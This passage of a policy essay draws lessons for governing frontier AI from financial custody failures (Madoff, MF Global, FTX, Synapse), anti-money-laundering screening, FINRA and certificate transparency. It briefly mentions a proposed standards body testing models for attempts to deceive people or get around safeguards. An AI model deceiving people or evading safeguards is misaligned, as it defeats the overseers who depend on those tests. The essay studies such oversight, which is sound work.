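A court appoints a trustee to run the liquidation, so the managers who lost the assets do not decide how to return them. The largest test was the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. The trustee for its US brokerage returned about $106 billion to customers. They recovered everything they were owed, but the brokerage's general creditors lost heavily.

Unlike the famous frauds, Lehman shows that a broker can fail disastrously without its customers losing their savings. The rules may also deter theft. Crenshaw (2023), then an SEC commissioner, called the custody rule "an unsung hero of the frauds that were never perpetrated". That is plausible, but nobody can count frauds that did not happen, and the failures below cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

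### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, who ran a respected brokerage in New York, was his clients' investment adviser, broker and custodian at once. For decades he took in deposits, used them to pay withdrawals, and printed statements of trades he had not made. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed balances of about $65 billion. The court-appointed trustee, Irving Picard, estimated that clients who filed claims had lost about $17.5 billion in principal.

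The missing safeguard was an independent custodian, which the law at the time did not require. In 2003, the SEC had required advisers with custody of client assets to use a qualified custodian, but waived the surprise examination if that custodian sent statements directly to clients. An adviser that was also a broker-dealer could be its own custodian and send the statements itself. If Madoff's clients had compared the adviser's records with the custodian's, both sets would have come from Madoff.

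Oversight failed too. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never verified his trades with an independent third party. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository that holds most US securities, expecting them to call it and discover the fraud, but they did not. His outside accountant worked at a tiny firm that never did a genuine audit.

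Recovery was much better than the early reports suggested. Picard, the trustee, recovered more than $14 billion, largely by suing investors who had withdrawn more than they had put in, and a separate Justice Department fund paid out over $4 billion by the end of 2024. But investors waited up to 16 years, and Picard counted only the cash they had put in, not the profits shown on their statements.

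The SEC tightened its custody rule in 2009, after the frauds of Madoff and the financier Allen Stanford, according to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*. The rule treats an adviser that holds its own clients' assets as a special danger. Such an adviser must now get an annual accountant's report on its internal controls, and the accountant must check the assets against the records of a custodian unconnected with the adviser. The accountant must be registered with, and inspected by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors.

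### MF Global

MF Global shows how a custodian can change under pressure. It was a large broker in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Jon Corzine, a former governor of New Jersey and former head of Goldman Sachs, took over in 2010 and tried to turn it into an investment bank. The firm built up a position of about $6.3 billion in bonds issued by indebted European governments. As confidence in those bonds fell in October 2011, lenders demanded more collateral and the firm ran short of cash.

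US law required MF Global to keep futures customers' money separate from its own, under different rules from the SEC's. During its last week, the firm used that money to meet its own obligations. James Giddens, the trustee for its brokerage, found a shortfall of about $1.6 billion. He also described an accounting method, lawful at the time, that let the firm set aside less than it owed to customers trading on foreign exchanges. Managers came to see the difference as a source of cash.

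The firm segregated customer money, but its own employees could override the segregation. They calculated the balances after making transfers, using records that lagged behind, and no outsider had to approve a payment. SIPC's guarantee did not cover futures accounts either. Giddens nevertheless recovered enough to repay customers in full by 2014, partly from the firm's affiliates and banks. Corzine paid a $5 million penalty in 2017 and accepted a ban from running a futures broker.

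The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these brokers, abolished the accounting method in 2013. It also required a senior executive to approve large withdrawals of the firm's own money, kept in customer accounts as a cushion, and to notify regulators at once. The approval rule makes it harder for executives to claim they did not know about a withdrawal, though it would not stop one willing to break the law.

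### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. Customers sent it dollars and digital coins, and under its terms of service the coins remained theirs. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. Customers' dollars went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and the exchange's software let Alameda run a negative balance of up to $65 billion without the automatic sales that other traders faced.

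FTX did not effectively separate customers' money from its own, and it had little to enforce that separation, with no independent custodian, functioning board or reliable accounts. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A court sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison in 2024.

Two FTX subsidiaries were legally required to keep customers' property separate from their own. LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, was subject to CFTC rules, and its customers' property remained intact. FTX Japan was subject to Japanese segregation rules and let customers start withdrawing again in February 2023. Both subsidiaries were smaller and had their own managers, which may also have helped. Still, the two cases are good evidence that an enforced legal barrier can protect people from an owner who is stealing elsewhere.

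Under the liquidators' plan, which a court confirmed in October 2024, most customers would get about 119% of their claims, partly because FTX's remaining investments had risen in price. But those claims were based on November 2022 prices, as the law required. Someone who had left one bitcoin with FTX had a claim of about $16,900 and would get roughly $20,000, about a third of the price of a bitcoin, which was by then over $60,000.

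### Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies connected financial apps to the banks that held their customers' deposits. The banks often held many customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much each customer owned. When Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024, its ledger did not match the banks' records, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money.

Jelena McWilliams, the trustee, reported in June 2024 that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held about $180 million. She estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. Federal deposit insurance did not cover it, because that insurance pays only when a bank fails, and none of these banks had failed. Some customers later received most of their money, while others received almost none.

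The safeguard that failed was reconciliation, the regular comparison of one party's records with another's. If the banks had checked each customer's balance against their own records every day, they would have noticed the gap while it was small. In September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed that banks holding such pooled accounts do this. Customers can be harmed even if no one is dishonest, since a custodian with bad records may not know whose money it has.

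### The rules change with the regulator

After FTX collapsed, the SEC tried to widen its custody rule. Gensler (2023), then the agency's chair, noted in *Statement on Proposed Rules Regarding Investment Adviser Custody* that Congress had given the agency new powers in 2010, partly because of Madoff's fraud. According to The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review*, the 2023 proposal would have covered all client assets instead of only funds and securities, and would have strengthened the segregation of those assets in case a custodian became insolvent.

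Critics thought the proposal made lawful custody of cryptocurrency nearly impossible. Uyeda (2023), another commissioner, described a "no-win" scenario in which advisers could keep crypto at a bank, but bank regulators warned banks against holding it. SEC staff accounting guidance caused a similar dispute in March 2022 by requiring custodians to record customers' crypto on their own balance sheets. Commissioner Hester Peirce argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) that this kept experienced banks out and that, if a custodian failed, customers' coins might be treated as the custodian's property. If she was right, guidance meant to reveal a risk had weakened the separation between customers' assets and the custodian's.

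After a change of administration, the SEC rescinded the accounting guidance in January 2025. On 12 June 2025 it withdrew the custody proposal along with 13 others (Alston & Bird, *SEC Withdraws Multiple Rule Proposals*, 2025). In September its staff said that, subject to conditions, they would not object if advisers used state-chartered trust companies to hold crypto.

On 1 October 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to make that position a rule and to let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves in some circumstances. A crypto bill had failed in the Senate the month before, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *SEC proposes crypto custody rules for investment advisers*. The comment period runs until 7 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*, so the older custody rule remains in force.

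An adviser could use the new exception only if no qualified custodian would take the asset, and would have to recheck every quarter. Expense would not justify using the exception. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026) listed further conditions: two people must authorise each transfer, each client's coins must have their own address on the network, and an accountant must report on the controls every year. Clients would lack the FDIC and SIPC protection that banks and brokers can offer. For clients other than regulated funds, the rule would generally not cover Bitcoin or Ether, because the SEC does not regard them as funds or securities.

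The same proposal would remove one of the safeguards added after Madoff. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), accountants would still have to be independent but would no longer need to register with the oversight board or submit to its inspections. The SEC reasons that the board inspects audits of public companies and does not examine work done only for the custody rule. The change may be a sensible saving, but it also shows how a safeguard can disappear years after the scandal that produced it, when its cost is easier to see than its benefit.

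This history supports the worry about institutional drift, since the SEC reversed direction after three years and a change of chair. But its binding rules changed more slowly than its informal guidance. Staff issued the accounting guidance without a full rule-making, and the agency dropped it just as easily. To replace the custody rule, the SEC has to publish a new proposal and invite comments, as the law firm Paul Hastings pointed out. The 1962 rule has survived many changes of leadership.

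### Doing without a custodian

Cryptocurrency lets people avoid the problem by holding their own assets. A secret number, the private key, authorises transfers, and whoever has it controls the coins. Investors who keep their own keys do not need to trust an exchange, and FTX could not have lent their coins to Alameda. Peirce said regulators should "zealously protect investors' right to self-custody". She distinguished this from the SEC proposal's use of "self-custody" to mean an adviser holding a client's keys.

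Self-custody removes the risk of a dishonest custodian, but it also means nobody can reset a lost password. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2017 that between 2.8 million and 3.8 million bitcoins were lost for good, or 17–23% of those then in existence. Most were probably early coins whose owners had thought them nearly worthless, so the proportion is a poor guide to how much careful investors lose today. Chainalysis also counted about 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, worth $713 million. In February of that year, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit.

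Custodians thus concentrate losses that self-custody would scatter. The loss records can't establish which is safer per dollar, because nobody knows exactly how much people hold each way. Some investors divide a key among several people or devices, so that a thief needs more than one part and the owner can lose one without losing the coins. Advisers would also face the risk of loss. Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026) warned that losing even a fraction of a key can permanently cut off a client's coins.

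Self-custody of money differs from broad access to dangerous technology in who bears the loss. Someone who mislays the key to their own funds becomes poorer, while someone who mishandles a dangerous pathogen, or uses an AI model to attack a hospital, harms people who never agreed to the risk. Self-custody is therefore a poor model for access to such technology, though it sometimes appeals because people who hold the thing themselves need no guardian.

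### What carries over to dangerous technology

The same difference limits how useful the custody rules are as a model for gatekeeping. Those rules protect clients from their custodian, but a gatekeeper for dangerous technology also has to protect outsiders from the clients. In finance, separate rules on customer screening serve that purpose. Clients choose their broker, read its statements and can move their money if they become suspicious. The people whom a misused technology would harm have none of these protections, so a regulator or some other body would have to receive the gatekeeper's reports on their behalf.

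Missing money also leaves evidence. If customers own a million shares and the depository has 900,000, something is wrong, whatever the broker claims. But copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there learns nothing about copies elsewhere. Physical materials are closer to money in this respect, unless they can replicate.

Reconciliation is still useful when people access the technology through a service. An outside inspector could compare the developer's list of approved users with a separate cloud company's logs, and ask about every account that appears in only one. This could reveal a favoured customer who skipped the vetting or an employee using the model for private purposes, but not a stolen copy running on somebody else's computers.

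The remedies for lost money work poorly for dangerous technology. Any dollars could compensate Madoff's victims, and the trustee could recover them from people who had received too much, but nobody can take back knowledge of how to make a weapon. SIPC's payments work because losses can be measured in money and brokers as a group can usually afford to cover them. Insurance might cover a company whose network an approved user attacked, but it could not restore lives lost in an epidemic, and the damage could exceed the custodian's assets.

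Segregating customer assets is only a partial model for AI, since a developer has to run the model it guards. The reserve formula is a closer precedent than full segregation because it lets a broker use customers' cash for a defined purpose and forbids other uses. A developer could likewise be free to run a restricted model for vetted customers and safety tests, but need outside consent to use it against a competitor. Judging purpose is much harder than calculating a reserve, though, and a rule that depends on judgement gives a custodian under pressure more room to bend it.

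Separation of roles is easier to carry over from finance to AI. The people who approve users need not be able to copy the weights, and moving the weights could require two people from different parts of the organisation. MF Global shows the danger of relying on internal separation alone, because everyone who could have stopped the transfers of customer money worked for a firm that was about to run out of money. At least one of the people who must consent should have a different employer.

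Outside inspection would also suit laboratories and AI companies, as long as inspectors check the custodian's records against a source the custodian does not control. Madoff's examiners and accountant never did this. Surprise visits, direct reports to the regulator and an explanation whenever an inspector leaves would suit them too. Yearly visits alone would be too slow, because someone could copy a model's weights in far less time than MF Global took to drain its customers' accounts.

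Planning for a custodian's failure may be the most neglected of these safeguards. When a broker fails, its ordinary creditors cannot claim its customers' assets, and a trustee replaces its managers. A bankrupt AI developer's model would normally be among its most valuable property, so whoever ran the bankruptcy would have reason to sell it for as much as possible. A custody agreement could forbid the developer to pledge the weights as security for a loan, much as brokers' banks must give up any claim on the reserve account. It could also specify who may buy the weights, who monitors approved users during the sale, and when to destroy the remaining copies.

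## Banks and brokers that screen customers

Besides looking after customers' assets, banks and brokers have to decide who may become a customer. Governments require this to hinder money laundering (disguising the source of criminal money). The firms must check who their customers are, watch how they use their accounts, and report suspicious behaviour. Screening customers is closer to gatekeeping a dangerous technology than holding assets is, because it is meant to protect the public from the customers.

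### How a bank screens a customer

In the United States, most of these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments. Screening begins with a know-your-customer check, in which a new customer gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and the bank verifies them, often against a passport or driving licence. The bank also checks the name against the government's sanctions lists. For companies, a rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify anyone who owned 25% or more, along with one person in charge. Five owners with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, so a criminal who split ownership this way only needed a plausible person to name as the manager.

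The bank then works out what normal use of the account would look like. If a café expects to deposit $5,000 in cash a week and starts depositing $50,000, the bank's software raises an alert. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious, and a customer who splits up a deposit to avoid that report commits a crime.

An analyst reviews each alert and closes it if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days. Investigators can search these reports for names and accounts. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued over it. The bank must still decide whether to keep the customer, because filing a report does not oblige it to close the account.

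Few alerts lead to follow-up from law enforcement. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found that the institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that rate held for all the reports, law enforcement followed up about once for every 600 alerts. The banks have an interest in showing that the rules waste their money, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

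A bank risks fines, prosecution and limits on its growth if it keeps a criminal customer, but it usually loses only the profit on the account if it turns away a lawful one. In a hypothetical case, a bank earns $1,000 a year from each small money-transfer business it serves, and one in 1,000 of these businesses will bring it a $5 million penalty that year. The expected penalty is $5,000 per client, so the bank saves money by dropping all of them, even though 999 in 1,000 would have brought no penalty.

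### Does screening reduce crime?

In the best-known estimate, *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It thought that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system. In *Anti-money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), the financial crime researcher Ronald Pol estimated that authorities recovered less than 0.1% of criminal finances through anti-money-laundering policy, while firms spent over a hundred times that amount on compliance.

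Both estimates depend on a guess about how much criminal money exists. More seriously, they leave out the crimes that screening deters. UNODC put all criminal proceeds in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion. If screening had prevented crimes worth 2% of that, the benefit would have been $42 billion, about 13 times the amount that a 0.2% seizure rate implies. But nobody has measured how much crime screening prevents, and the amount could be close to zero.

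Some evidence shows that criminals react to screening. In *Drug Money and Bank Deposits*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams studied a system of controls that Colombia introduced in 2008. Bank deposits then fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking, and banks that had relied on those deposits lent less in other towns, including ones with little or no trafficking. The controls therefore drove some money out of the banks, but they also reduced lending to borrowers who had nothing to do with drugs. The study does not establish that traffickers sold fewer drugs. Gatekeepers for other dangerous things also have difficulty telling whether screening prevents harm, because people who give up before applying leave no record.

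### Danske Bank and TD Bank

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired an Estonian branch when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007. The branch had about 10,000 customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which Danske hired to investigate, examined about 6,200 of the riskiest customers and found the vast majority suspicious. Nobody has established how much of the €200 billion was criminal.

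Danske's head office should have supervised its Estonian branch, but the branch ran its own computer system and kept many records in Estonian or Russian. Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because of the cost. The bank also had a reason not to look closely, since in 2011 the branch produced about 11% of the group's pre-tax profit from 0.5% of its assets. Some employees helped customers hide who they were. Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, warned managers in December 2013, but the bank didn't finish closing the non-resident business until about the end of 2015. Estonia ordered the branch to shut in 2019. In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States, in a settlement of about $2 billion.

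In October 2024, the US arm of TD Bank, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and to breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that from January 2018 to April 2024 it had not monitored $18.3 trillion of transactions, or 92% of its total volume. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A member of one network gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. TD's executives had held down spending on compliance while the business grew.

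The punishment included an outside monitor and a cap on the assets of TD's US retail banks. The cap suits the offence unusually well, because the bank had spent less on safeguards in order to grow. But the authorities imposed it only after at least six years of failure. A bank that doesn't monitor its transactions also can't know how much laundering it missed.

### Lawful customers whom banks drop

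Banks call it "de-risking" when they end relationships with whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of banks providing cross-border payment services to other banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that defends charities' access to banking, found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were more common than closed accounts, which affected about 6%.

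Banks drop customers partly because they fear punishment, but the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor. The two are hard to separate, because screening costs make a small charity or money-transfer firm unprofitable. A bank may also refuse to say why it closed an account, partly because it must keep suspicious activity reports secret, and the customer then has no accusation to answer.

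Politicians disagree about which exclusions are wrong. From 2013, the Justice Department under President Obama investigated banks that processed payments for payday lenders and other businesses it associated with fraud. Critics said officials were pushing banks to drop lawful companies. The department ended the programme in 2017. In August 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directing regulators to stop criticising banks for damage to their reputations and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. That December, the agency that supervises national banks reported that the nine largest had restricted services to industries such as oil, firearms and cryptocurrency.

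The order gives banks a reason to fear turning customers away as well as accepting them, which corrects some of the imbalance. It also shows how the politicians who oversee a gatekeeper can change whom it accepts without changing its owners or staff. A bank could get into trouble under one president for serving a customer and under the next for refusing that customer.

### FINRA, an overseer that the industry pays for

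Brokers have similar screening duties, and in the US a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), checks whether they carry them out. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. In March 2025, it fined two Robinhood companies $26 million, partly because they had opened thousands of accounts without properly verifying customers' identities. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and most could not stay in business if it expelled them.

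The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Its supervision has grown, according to an essay on AI regulation from the Cato Institute. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change rules and review punishments. More recently, a federal appeals court ruled preliminarily that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

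FINRA also limits the industry's influence through its board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Critics doubt that this is enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules.

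FINRA can also label a brokerage as high-risk, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label. The law professor Andrew Tuch read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or registered offering, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. Misconduct may have been rare, but it is hard to believe there was none on mergers in six years that included a financial crisis.

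### Screening the customers of computing companies

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to screen customers as banks do. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. A provider would identify customers who rent more than a set amount, keep records, and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than restricting sales of AI chips, because a provider can control how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

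The scheme would avoid much of the banks' trouble with false alarms, since few customers rent enough computing to train a leading model. But it would share other weaknesses with bank screening. A developer could split its work among several providers, as a launderer splits a cash deposit, so the government would have to combine their reports. Some of the largest developers own their data centres and would be screening themselves. Running a stolen model also takes much less computing than training one, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers could miss someone using a stolen model.

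Denton, who works at the Bank of England, suggested in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that the payment system could help control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies would register the accounts that their agents use, regulators could cap spending, and payment firms could cut off a dangerous agent. Denton argued that even imperfect controls could hinder unwanted behaviour if they were central enough. They would hinder an agent that has to buy things, but would do little against one that breaks into other people's computers instead.

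Lawmakers would also have to decide how severely to punish gatekeepers for mistakes. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher considered firms that check whether companies comply with AI laws. She rejected strict liability, which would make these firms pay for a failure even if they had been careful. Unlike accountants, they have no settled principles to follow, because AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. She expected firms facing strict liability to monitor too much and too inefficiently, much as banks drop customers they cannot be sure of. She preferred rules on the firms' independence and on public disclosure of how they test.

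### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, borrowed a different idea from finance. He called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal supervision. It would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on benchmarks that it updates regularly. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The models would be tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.

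Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less capable ones. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis wanted its board to include independent experts and open-source representatives. He expected industry to provide most of its funding because top researchers and large-scale testing are expensive.

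Critics saw a danger of capture. Tech Trenches objected that the companies would fund the body, help design its first tests and, through those tests, influence where it draws the line between frontier and other models. Hassabis said the body should eventually write tests that developers have not seen, but he set no date. A 30-day wait also burdens a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared the funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

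Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, gave the fullest reply. He would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats and let them block industry's preferred candidates for the independent seats. Computing providers would pay a levy, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold funding. A government supervisor would set the threshold for membership and write a rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one. Thomas also expected developers to want their rivals inspected.

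These measures answer much of the objection about money and the threshold. The levy is weaker than it looks, because some of the largest computing providers also develop AI models or invest in developers. Rivalry among big developers is a safeguard when a rule hurts one more than another, but all of them may benefit from a rule that keeps newcomers out. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from paying for the writing of the standards. Companies would fund shared testing equipment, and they could not withdraw their funding without breaking the agreement that gives evaluators access to their models.

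Thomas noted that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and thought a private board would be better protected from a change of government. But courts allow private bodies to use coercive power only if public officials keep the final say, so the board could not be fully independent of politics. The Cato Institute essay proposed several specialised testing bodies, each under a different federal agency. The capture of one body would then do less damage, though developers might look for the most lenient one. Under the proposal, decisions to block a model would be made by the government or promptly and independently reviewed by an agency.

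Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would accept voluntary tests at first only if there was a clear plan to make them compulsory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

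### Regulating the company instead of the model

Each of these schemes needs a rule about whom it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the rule should depend on the company, not its models. The paper criticises SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and, in later drafts, only if the computing cost at least $100 million. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

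Counting the calculations is also difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. Developers could exploit these decisions to keep a model just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing instead. They pointed out that US law often regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

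Overseeing the whole company helps with the trusted-custodian problem because a regulator can examine how the company protects trade secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders, even between releases. Testing a finished model reveals little about whether its developer has started neglecting security or ignoring its safety staff. The main weakness of company-wide oversight is that it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The companies could also capture their regulator, since there are only five to ten US firms at the frontier by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

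Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and require AI companies to hold charters, as national banks do. Her proposal, not yet a bill in November 2026, would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Renewal would force the government to consider whether a company still deserves the trust it earned under earlier leaders, but it would also give whichever party controlled Congress a chance to punish a company it disliked. Ten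 years could also be too long between reviews, since Danske's Estonian branch moved €200 billion in less time.

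## Certificate authorities on the web

Banks screen their customers in private, and regulators may take years to discover that a bank has screened them badly. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, used to work in private too. After a Dutch authority failed in 2011, browser makers gradually made certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue.

### What an authority vouches for

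When someone visits a bank's website, the browser encrypts what it sends, but encryption doesn't help if an impostor is at the other end. The bank therefore applies in advance to a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the bank's web address, for example by emailing a code to the registered owner. The authority then signs a certificate, a file that links the address to the bank's encryption key. The bank's server sends this certificate to each visitor's browser, which checks the signature against a built-in list of authorities and warns the visitor if the check fails. A valid certificate doesn't mean that the site's owner is honest, since a swindler can get one for a site he owns.

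Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. In 2017, Firefox trusted 58 companies, government agencies and nonprofits, according to Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate company SSLMate (Ayer, 2017, in *Alum Adventures*). Ayer wrote that the main safeguard at the time was a yearly audit, but he thought it had limited value because auditors look more at documented procedures than at whether an authority always follows them.

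Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site. A bank that chooses the best authority is still at risk from the worst one, because browsers would accept a false certificate from either. If each of the 58 authorities had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a serious failure each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.99^58, or about 44%.

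The list also understates how many organisations have this power, because authorities can pass it on. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had vouched since 2009 for a network of authorities run by the US government. As far as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, could tell, this made browsers trust every certificate from that network, including those from unaudited authorities. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that Symantec never told Mozilla about the arrangement.

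### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated DigiNotar's collapse, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) presents the findings.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they found the mismatch. They cancelled the false certificates they knew about, hired a security company, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that they did not promptly tell customers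 or the government.

They had missed a certificate for Google's sites. From 4 to 29 August, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, an attacker used it to pose as Google and intercept people's traffic, which may have exposed their emails and passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They called this a very rough guide to the number of users, because many people can share an address and one person can use several.

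The public found out on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar did, when a Gmail user posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. If the attacker had impersonated a smaller company, Chrome would probably have shown no warning.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had altered them. Browser makers therefore had to reject genuine DigiNotar certificates along with the false ones. The Dutch government took over the company's operations on 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers needed longer to switch, and its government certificates stayed valid until 28 September and most of the others until November.

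### Publishing every certificate

DigiNotar's records were worthless as a check on the company because it held the only copy. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) set out the first standard for it.

An authority sends each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. Browsers can then refuse certificates that lack timestamps. Chrome has required publication in at least two logs for certificates issued after April 2018. Chrome will therefore reject a false certificate unless the intruder who issued it also publishes it.

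The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones without detection. Each log uses a Merkle tree, in which a computer reduces each certificate to a short fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, makes a new fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left. Changing any old certificate would change that final fingerprint, which outsiders have already recorded. The tree also lets an operator prove with little data that a log includes a particular certificate. In a log of about a million certificates, the proof takes 20 fingerprints, because 2^20 is about a million. If the operator can't supply the proof for a certificate it has timestamped, the failure is evidence against the operator. Because of these checks, nobody has to trust log operators much more than they trust the authorities.

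On 14 September 2015, Symantec logged a pre-certificate (a signed draft that authorities submit before the final version) for google.com. Google, which had not asked for it, found it in the logs and announced the discovery four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec had created it during an internal test, and Google had no reason to think that users were at risk.

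Detection was much slower for a site that nobody was watching closely. Symantec issued four certificates for example.com, a site reserved for use in documentation. Mozilla dates them to July 2016. Nobody reported them for six months, until Ayer noticed them by chance because he had used example.com to demonstrate a program that searches the logs.

The logs also do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker may need it for only a few hours. They do not record how the authority checked the applicant, so a careless approval can look the same as a careful one. They also reveal information that honest organisations may want to keep private. If a company gets a certificate for a server named after an unannounced product, its competitors can find the name in the logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), the successor standard, has a section on such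 leaks.

### How browser makers removed Symantec

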